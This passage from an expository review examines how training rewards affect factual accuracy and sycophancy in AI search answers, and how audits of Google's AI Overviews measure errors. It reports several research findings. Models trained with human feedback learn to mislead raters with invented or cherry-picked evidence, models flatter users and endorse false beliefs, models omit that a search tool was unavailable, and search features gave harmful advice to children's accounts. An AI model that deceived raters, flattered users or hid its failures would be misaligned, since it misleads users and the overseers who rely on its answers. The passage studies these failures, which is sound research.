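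Nearly a third of its claims still lacked support, though an unsupported claim isn't always false. The test also used the same kind of automatic check as the training, though with different models. Nobody verified the answers by hand, which the researchers estimated would cost about $4 per answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to pass this kind of check.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a score of 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between it and a set of saved web pages, and 0 if it finds even one. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also scores 1.

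Because correct answers and abstentions earn equal rewards, the exact solution with a KL penalty keeps their ratio on any one question the same, and only wrong answers lose probability. A model that often answers a question correctly should therefore keep doing so, while one that never gets it right should abstain.

The results for Qwen3-8B roughly fit this. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. The model abstained on 55% of the questions, and its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). Across both tests of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

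A vague answer also contradicts nothing, and only the KL penalty discourages it. In one experiment, the model drifted towards short, uninformative answers when the penalty's weight, β, was 0.001, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The training barely affected other skills, such as following instructions and writing code, partly because the researchers stopped a run if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%.

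They also trained the same model using the share of supported claims as the reward. Errors in long answers fell almost as far, to 40.6%, but the model's score on a general helpfulness test dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. This baseline seems to have left out the relevance term that the Meta team added to solve the same problem, so the comparison doesn't show that the all-or-nothing reward beats Meta's full reward.

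### Paying for what an answer should contain

A reward that only penalises unsupported claims gives the model no reason to include anything difficult. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, add a checklist for each question. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, list the points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merges the lists. The reward is:

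reward = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

G is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise. C measures how much of the checklist the answer covers, and W again records whether a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Required points contribute up to 0.8 of C, and optional points can add up to 0.2, but only after the answer covers all the required ones.

Suppose a question about a herbicide has four required points: the dose, the season, the risk to pets and the waiting time. Leaving W aside, an answer that correctly gives only the dose scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.58, while one that correctly covers three points scores 0.74. If the reward measured only support, both would score 1, and training would not encourage the model to mention the risk to pets.

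The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist covered | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone more than doubled the share of fully supported answers but halved coverage. The combined reward improved both, although support was 13 points lower than when support alone was rewarded. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, support rose only modestly, from 21.4% to 27.3%.

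One test asked models for biographies without giving them any documents, and the share of fully supported answers stayed near zero whatever the reward. Wang and colleagues explain that the models hadn't learned enough about the people, and that this training didn't teach them more. This is a good reason for search operators to retrieve documents as well as train their models.

Errors can fall much further when the checker can compare answers with a complete record. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that compresses long histories of user behaviour and answers questions about them. During training, a reward model checked each answer against the uncompressed history for invented facts, omissions, wrong dates and faulty reasoning. In a test of 1,000 questions, the share of answers with invented facts fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, while incomplete answers rose slightly. The open web has no such record,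 so this result is a better guide to what one might hope for when searching a company's own files than when searching the web.

Other work focuses on how claims are checked. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards the model for each sentence of its reasoning that the evidence supports, as well as for a correct final answer. To avoid live searches, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist prepared in advance and a reward model for truthfulness. *FARCA* (2026) identifies the fact-checker's mistakes as a main bottleneck and adjusts the reward according to how reliable each verdict is.

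### Supported by a page, or true?

Most of these methods reward agreement with documents, which isn't the same as truth. Suppose a shop's web page wrongly states that dogs can go back on a lawn as soon as someone has sprayed it. An answer that repeats this and links to the page is grounded but inaccurate. Another answer accurately advises keeping dogs off until the grass is dry, but it isn't grounded, because the model learned this in pre-training and none of the retrieved pages mention it.

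A reward that compares answers with the retrieved page gives the first answer full marks and the second none. Training on many such cases would make the model more faithful to its sources, but less accurate wherever those sources are wrong. If the reward instead compared answers with independent pages from vets, the second answer would probably score higher, so what the model learns to treat as true depends on the evidence chosen for checking.

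Whether a reward favors true answers also depends on how it uses that evidence. The Meta team's reward credits only claims with positive support, so a true statement earns nothing if the search finds no evidence for it. Chen, Asai and colleagues check only for contradictions, so a false statement passes if none of the saved pages mentions the subject. They describe their reward as a proxy for factual correctness. TruthRL comes closest to rewarding truth itself because it uses stored answers, but it requires questions whose answers are already established.

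Theoretical work can make the same substitution. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala does not define truth separately from the documents. It treats as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

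Grounding is still worth training for because a reader can check a grounded answer by opening the link. Grounding is an easier standard to meet than truth, yet many generated answers fail it, including some of Google's AI Overviews. When the operator has good reason to trust the documents, such as a manufacturer's manual for its own product, a grounded answer will usually be accurate too.

### Conflicting, satirical and outdated pages

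The main results of these studies don't separate satirical or outdated pages from other sources, so the effect of training on answers that use such pages must be partly inferred. Wei and colleagues warn that retrieved documents can be wrong and mislead the model. Their reward has an advantage here, because an answer that repeats a page's false claim earns −1. Their training raised Llama's correct answers by 6.7 points with documents but lowered them by 1.1 without. Llama had evidently learned to use documents better, but it may have improved at finding the right sentence rather than at rejecting false ones.

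Satire is a good test of what a model can learn from its input. Developers could include posts like the joke behind the AI Overview about Jake Paul in the training prompts, and reward the model for answering that the fight hasn't taken place yet. The model could then learn from cues such as the account's name, the date of the fight and the lack of any news report.

This works only if the cues reach the model. If the retrieval software passes on the text of a post without the account name, a joke and a genuine report can look exactly the same. The model's probabilities depend only on its input, so training could not make it treat the two differently.

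Training on outdated pages can reward wrong answers over correct ones. Suppose regulators withdraw a herbicide in March, but the training evidence dates from January. In April, a correct answer contradicts the saved pages and gets no reward, while the old advice gets full reward. Updating the evidence fixes this for the next round of training, but the facts will keep changing after the model's release. It is probably better to reward habits that don't go out of date, such as preferring the more recent of two official pages and telling the reader how old the information is.

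When good sources disagree, the best answer may be to report the disagreement. A reward that allows only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" can't credit such an answer, and Kalai and colleagues accept that these categories are incomplete. A checklist like Wang's could include the disagreement as a required point. But attributing every claim to a source isn't enough. "According to a Facebook post, Jake Paul won" is true and fully supported, so it could pass a fact-check, but it would still mislead anyone who didn't know the account was a joke.

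### Error rates in current models

The documentation for recent models more often describes improvement over an older model than an error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the text gives no rates. OpenAI cautions that these cases are unusually difficult, so any rates from them would overstate errors in ordinary use. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always explain its tests properly.

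Other announcements have the same gap. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. According to the *Public evidence library*, which collects company claims, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether the rate fell from 20% to about 10% or from 2% to about 1%.

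OpenAI published factuality rates for GPT-5 with search in August 2025. A chart from that release, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers prompts from real ChatGPT use.

| Model, with browsing | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
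| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Both GPT-5 models made fewer errors than the older models listed below them, but gave slightly fewer correct claims per response. GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong. If those errors were spread evenly across responses, nearly 30% of responses would contain at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most errors were minor or concentrated in a few responses.

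The figures for short, difficult questions are much worse. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 got 44% of SimpleQA test questions right and 52% wrong. It declined to answer only about 4%, which is the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. The addendum doesn't specify whether the model could search, but it probably couldn't, given the high error rate. The gap between 52% and 4.5% doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the questions are so different.

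Claude Mythos Preview did better in April 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, reports that it got 70.2% correct on SimpleQA Verified, a related test. On a harder test in 12 languages, it was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and answered "unsure" on 55.2%. That test used facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language, and pre-training handles such rarely repeated facts badly. Answering "unsure" that often is sensible for a model working from memory, but someone using a search engine would want it to look the answer up.

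A search system also has to disclose when it couldn't search. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message omitted that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

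## Can alignment training itself make answers worse?

Alignment training can make answers worse because it strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward. If the reward is people's approval, a model can earn it by being right, but also by agreeing with them, sounding certain or adding links that look like evidence. Training examples can also make answers worse, even when they contain no errors.

### When a persuasive mistake beats "I don't know"

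Suppose people ask a model about a herbicide ban it knows nothing about. It can admit this, make an obvious error, or make a persuasive error with a confident tone and a plausible reason. The reward is the share of raters who approve of the answer. Raters miss 30% of persuasive errors and 5% of obvious ones. Only 20% of raters approve of "I don't know", because it doesn't help them.

The table applies the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, with β at 0.1. All the figures are invented.

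| Answer | Approval | Before training | After training | After training, if raters miss only 10% of persuasive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 60% | 64% | 85% |
| Obvious error | 0.05 | 30% | 7% | 10% |
| Persuasive error | 0.30 | 10% | 29% | 5% |

Training lowers the total share of errors from 40% to 36%, so the model looks slightly better. But the errors that raters fail to notice double, from 4.5% of all answers to 9%. In the last column, better-informed raters check the sources and miss only a tenth of the persuasive errors, and the same training makes those errors rarer.

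Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, even mistaken ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases it. When a user holds a mistaken belief, training will, to a first approximation, make the model endorse it more often if the model's possible answers that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than those that don't. Such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments. To correct for this, they derive a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

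Hiring more raters won't necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, so quality checks based on their agreement won't remove it. For example, hurried raters may all approve the same well-written mistake.

### Did models learn to fool their raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in an experiment with people. They trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. In one version, the reward model was trained on public votes on chatbot answers, and in another, on people's judgments of similar arguments. They also trained a separate model to write programs, rewarding it when its programs passed two simple tests.

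The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
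| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. The trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly, and it argued more consistently for wrong answers.

If raters miss this many errors, a penalty for wrong answers may not help either. Suppose people score answers as TruthRL does, with 1 for an answer they approve, −1 for an error they catch and 0 for "I don't know". If they miss 30% of persuasive errors, such an error scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so "I don't know" scores higher. If they miss 70%, the error averages +0.4 and scores higher than "I don't know". The penalty discourages such errors only if raters catch more than half of them.

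Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously criticize this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected its code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model never received the passages at all. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model had no passage to check answers against, training could reward little besides more persuasive arguments.

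Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment based on public votes, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They reran only one of the three experiments and used no human judges, so people might still accept too many of the remaining errors. They also agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

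Wen and colleagues found some evidence for the same remedy. When they rewarded models for actual correctness, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

A rater who judges a search answer without opening the cited pages has much the same limitation as the reward model that never received the passage. The original result is therefore a reasonable warning about collecting ratings this way, but weak evidence about training with well-informed raters.

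### Citations that win votes

People who use search models seem to prefer answers that look well supported. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where people typed a query and voted for the better of the answers from two anonymous search models. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

The researchers added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry formula to see which were associated with winning. Answers that were longer or had more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit advantage in either would give an otherwise equal answer about a 57% chance of winning.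 Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

A reward model trained on such votes could therefore score an irrelevant link almost as highly as a useful one. The results are only correlations, though, so people may have voted for something that often accompanies citations, such as broader coverage. Voters also knew what they wanted from their own queries, while an outside rater can only guess.

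Developers can address this problem with automatic checks that, much like factuality rewards, open each cited page and reward a citation only if the page supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues didn't train a model, so their study doesn't show how much these checks would help.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known failure in a product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

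OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

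OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. User reactions are poorly suited to catching sycophancy because people tend to like it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when trial users are happy. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes address the cause it identified, but the announcement came too early to include results.

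### Rewarding changes of mind

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a reward for persuasion itself. In three experiments, later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models told to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims the models made, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

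One method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift opinion most. At each turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This made the conversations 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The method doesn't change the Llama model, but it favours the same replies that reinforcement learning with this reward would.

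The difference was much larger between two versions of GPT-4o that differed in OpenAI's post-training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training to show what caused this.

The errors seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the most persuasive methods produced both more claims and a larger share of false ones. But when the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Checking each claim might therefore make a model more accurate without making it less convincing, although the experiments didn't test this. The size of the effect may also differ in search, where a model isn't normally told to win an argument.

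### Sycophancy without approval

Rewards for approval may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from three open families after each training stage. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with the user's opinion, and how often it was too accommodating when giving personal advice. The table averages the results across the three families.

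| Test of sycophancy | Pre-trained model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Accommodating advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

On average, most of the increase in the last two rows had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. In the SmolLM3 family, most of the rise in siding with opinions came even earlier, in an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Post-training also made the models less likely to give up a correct answer, so its overall effect was mixed.

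Automatic checks didn't prevent the problem either. In the OLMo 3 model family, the largest rise in siding with opinions (11.7 points) came in a final stage of reinforcement learning that used automatically verifiable rewards. Rewarding correct sums, for example, doesn't train a model to disagree with someone's politics.

These results don't fully rule out human approval as a cause. Other models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so their tendencies may have carried over. The preferred answers in the preference data also tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones, the kind of bias that Shapira and colleagues analyse.

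Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, provide direct evidence that training on example answers can make a model's answers worse. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models on the results. They tested the models on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

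On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when users included a false belief in the question, and to about 12 points when they said they were sad. For example, a warm model told an unhappy user who believed that the Earth was flat that this was right. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average in its main analysis.)

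Fine-tuning itself did not explain the warm models' extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same responses, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The warm models also refused harmful requests as often as the originals and, with one exception, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. An operator who ran only those tests could easily miss the increase in errors.

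The models answered from memory, so the study doesn't show whether retrieved documents would protect their accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

### Good examples in the wrong place

Examples that are correct and harmless in one setting can also teach a model to behave badly in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 acceptable answers about one subject and tested them on similar questions about another. They used a judge model to identify which of the models' answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned.

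| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of people's data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of risky acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

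The researchers call this context confusion. Questions about the two subjects had a similar structure and produced similar activations in the model, so training on one changed its responses to both. Reducing this similarity during training lessened the problem in most cases. Google's over-corrected images of historical figures look like a related failure.

Filtering the training data can't prevent context confusion, because each example is acceptable on its own. Broad safety tests barely detected it. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but in the privacy test, 50 good answers about people's data brought performance back to its starting level. Good examples in the prompt also removed most of the effect. However, developers have to know which subject is at risk before they can write the examples.

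Most of the training sets were artificial, and the test questions were designed to resemble them. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rate of bad answers but left it well above the starting level. The researchers also found the effect with 391 examples from Dolly, an existing public data set. Training on harmless questions about which option to avoid, such as which vehicle can get a flat tyre, made models more likely to discriminate when asked which job applicants to avoid.

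### Has sycophancy fallen in current models?

There is no clear evidence that sycophancy has fallen across current models. *FIGS* (2026) covers eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 500 conversations. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy clearly reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven became significantly colder. Operators can therefore reduce sycophancy without retraining, though usually with a colder tone.

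Besides the full passages and targeted examples, rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty has worked in controlled tests. TruthRL used such a reward and made wrong answers much rarer. But its test measured accuracy on factual questions, and a model that admits ignorance more often may still flatter people about their opinions.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. They also tested whether sycophancy distorts decisions. In their main experiment, 1,500 people stated which way they were leaning on matters such as investments and public policy, then made their choices. The chatbot used in the experiment gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

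Even so, the chatbot's advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no advice. On tasks with a correct answer, it also made decisions more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. A more sycophantic version weakened the effect, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. This gives companies some reason not to make their models more flattering, but it doesn't show that current levels of flattery are harmless for someone who asks a search engine to confirm a false belief.

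## What do tests of search products in use show?

The pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support most of what the overviews state, but many overviews contain at least one claim that those pages don't support. Testers and reporters have also found search products missing signs that a user was in danger and repeating jokes or lies posted online. How serious the problem looks depends a lot on what each test counts as an error.

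### When Google shows an overview

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues used software to enter 55,393 trending queries into Google from a location in Virginia, each in a fresh browser. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. For questions beginning with "how", the share was 84.3%.

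Overviews were rarer than average on politics (7.5%) and on law and government (9.6%), but more common on health (26.6%). Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices. Google says it holds overviews back on sensitive topics, but these figures are weak evidence of how it does so. Sports queries made up half of the sample and got an overview only 9.8% of the time, though they are not especially sensitive. The topic comparison also doesn't adjust for wording, and a trending political query may often be just a politician's name.

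### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues then checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews.

1. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into separate factual claims, about 13 on average.
2. Software downloaded the text of every cited page except those on social media and video sites.
3. The same model compared each claim with all the pages cited in that overview and gave it one of five labels.

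| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages contradict each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its sources the spacecraft would only loop around it. Another stated that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, which none of its sources mentioned. A claim that the sources omit may still be true.

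Two people checked samples of the model's work. When it split the overviews into claims, the model rarely garbled a claim, but it missed about a sixth of the facts. Its labels were right for 98 of 100 claims, and the other two labels were too lenient. Only 20 of those 100 claims were labelled "clear", though, so the check can't rule out that a few per cent of the "clear" claims lack support.

Other weaknesses raise the 11.0% figure. Some of the missing support may have been on the social media pages that the software skipped. If all of it was there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also produced false alarms, because the forecast on a cited page had changed by the time the software read it.

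In the same data, the sources supported every claim in only 41.9% of the overviews. That share would have been about 22% if unsupported claims had been spread evenly, so they are concentrated in some of the overviews. In 2.7% of all overviews, the sources supported fewer than half of the claims.

### Why better sources didn't solve the problem

The cited sites were fairly reputable, averaging 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1 built from expert and crowd ratings. The ordinary results on the same pages averaged 0.61. Much of this difference probably arose because the overviews cited fewer social media posts and videos, which made up 14% of their links and 41% of the ordinary ones. When Xu and colleagues compared only sites that also appear in another rating list, the gap fell below 0.01 for two of the three lists they tried.

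They found that source credibility and support for the claims were largely independent. This makes sense because credibility describes a page before the model reads it, while support describes what the model does with it afterwards. Most of the unsupported claims did not appear on any cited page, so replacing a cited page with a better one wouldn't necessarily have removed them.

Claims may be better supported on topics where the cited sites are more credible. After Xu and colleagues removed queries about live information, the sources supported 94.8% of claims about health, where the cited sites were fairly credible, and 85.9% of claims about shopping, where they were less so. But only 74 overviews were about health and 23 about shopping. By filtering documents better, an operator can improve what an overview cites but still leave many of its unsupported sentences in place. Reducing those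 requires training that rewards grounded answers, or a check on the finished text.

### How often is the answer right?

Xu and colleagues didn't test whether claims were true. The New York Times commissioned Oumi, a start-up that makes software for detecting unsupported claims, to test this. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains the method. Oumi typed SimpleQA's short, difficult questions into Google. GPT-5 compared each AI Overview with the stored answer, and Oumi's own model checked every claim against the cited sources.

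AI Overviews were 85% accurate in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% accurate in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Land. In a statement quoted by ADM+S, an Australian research centre, Google said that the "vast majority" of overviews are accurate. That claim is vague enough to be compatible with an accuracy of 91%.

Support was much weaker. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could fully assess, only 39% were both correct and supported in every claim. A third of all the claims lacked support, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Much of this difference may come from the method. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlight, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages, so a claim supported elsewhere on a page would fail only Oumi's test. The questions also differed, since SimpleQA's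 are deliberately obscure and trending searches mostly aren't.

The upgrade to Gemini 3 seems to have made overviews more accurate but less well supported. On the questions that Oumi could compare, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while those that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The comparison covered only 158 questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version of it. This addresses the errors but not whether the questions are realistic. According to TechSpot, Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 gives false answers 28% of the time without search. If the questions were of similar difficulty, search removes about two thirds of the errors.

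The complaint about realism matters most when people use the error rate to estimate the total number of wrong answers. Search Engine Land multiplied it by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an overview. If only 13.7% do, as in the sample of trending queries, the total falls from about 51 million an hour to 7 million, and that still assumes that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions.

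### What counts as an error in the news

Audits of news answers differ in how broadly they define a problem. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies 20%, so the 45% figure is more than double the share with major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

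The results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC study. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a repeat in 2026.

The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) is a narrower test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Its staff chose ten false claims that were spreading online in January and put them to 11 chatbots, which repeated them more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May but gave no overall rate in its public summary. The rate for ordinary news questions should be much lower, because the claims in the test had already fooled people.

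| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | A claim that the cited pages don't support | 11.0% of claims |
| Oumi, February 2026 | An answer that disagrees with a stored one | 9% of overviews |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% of answers |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeating a known false claim | over 28% of answers |

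These numbers are not interchangeable. For example, an answer that faithfully repeated a mistake from the only news site it cited would pass Xu and colleagues' test but could fail the other three.

More recent news tests had mixed results. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) covers six chatbots and describes large differences in accuracy between regions of the world. The chatbots also did badly when the question was flawed, which matters because people who have heard a false rumour tend to include it in their question.

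### Searching from a child's account

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) tests safety as well as accuracy. Between May and July 2026, the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 2,600 searches in AI Overviews and AI Mode from accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Google's SafeSearch filter was on throughout. The institute rated both features "Unacceptable Risk", its worst rating.

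Much of the test concerned mental health. For each feature, the institute identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a hotline or a medical referral, and counted how often one appeared. It set the pass mark at 95%.

| Prompts | AI Overview gave a hotline or referral | AI Mode did |
|---|---|---|
| All 214 | 58% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 63% | 77% |

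Some answers were more harmful than those that only left out a phone number. When a tester who had been searching about weight loss wrote that vomiting made them feel better, the AI Overview called this "completely normal" and explained the biology. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that closed in 2023. On the 11-year-old's account, AI Mode congratulated the tester on celebrating with cannabis. Both features gave instructions for making deepfakes, and did so more consistently when the tester mentioned a school project.

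AI Mode did better partly because it keeps track of the conversation. A tester who had searched for extreme dieting then asked about a red mark on their knuckles. The AI Overview suggested skin conditions, while AI Mode linked the mark to repeated vomiting and urged emergency care.

AI Overviews correctly answered 85–90% of questions with known answers, close to Oumi's figure. They rejected false premises only about half the time, compared with 80% for AI Mode. When asked how a US investigation of TikTok had ended, the AI Overview invented a $400 million settlement, although the investigation was still under way.

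The stereotype results fit the earlier distinction between explicit and implicit bias. On prompts about professionals, AI Overviews and AI Mode usually used "they" instead of guessing a surgeon's or nurse's sex, and both scored at least 4.78 out of 5. On BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer, AI Overviews scored 2.02 and AI Mode scored 1.45. They mostly chose the stereotyped answer and supported it with what looked like evidence.

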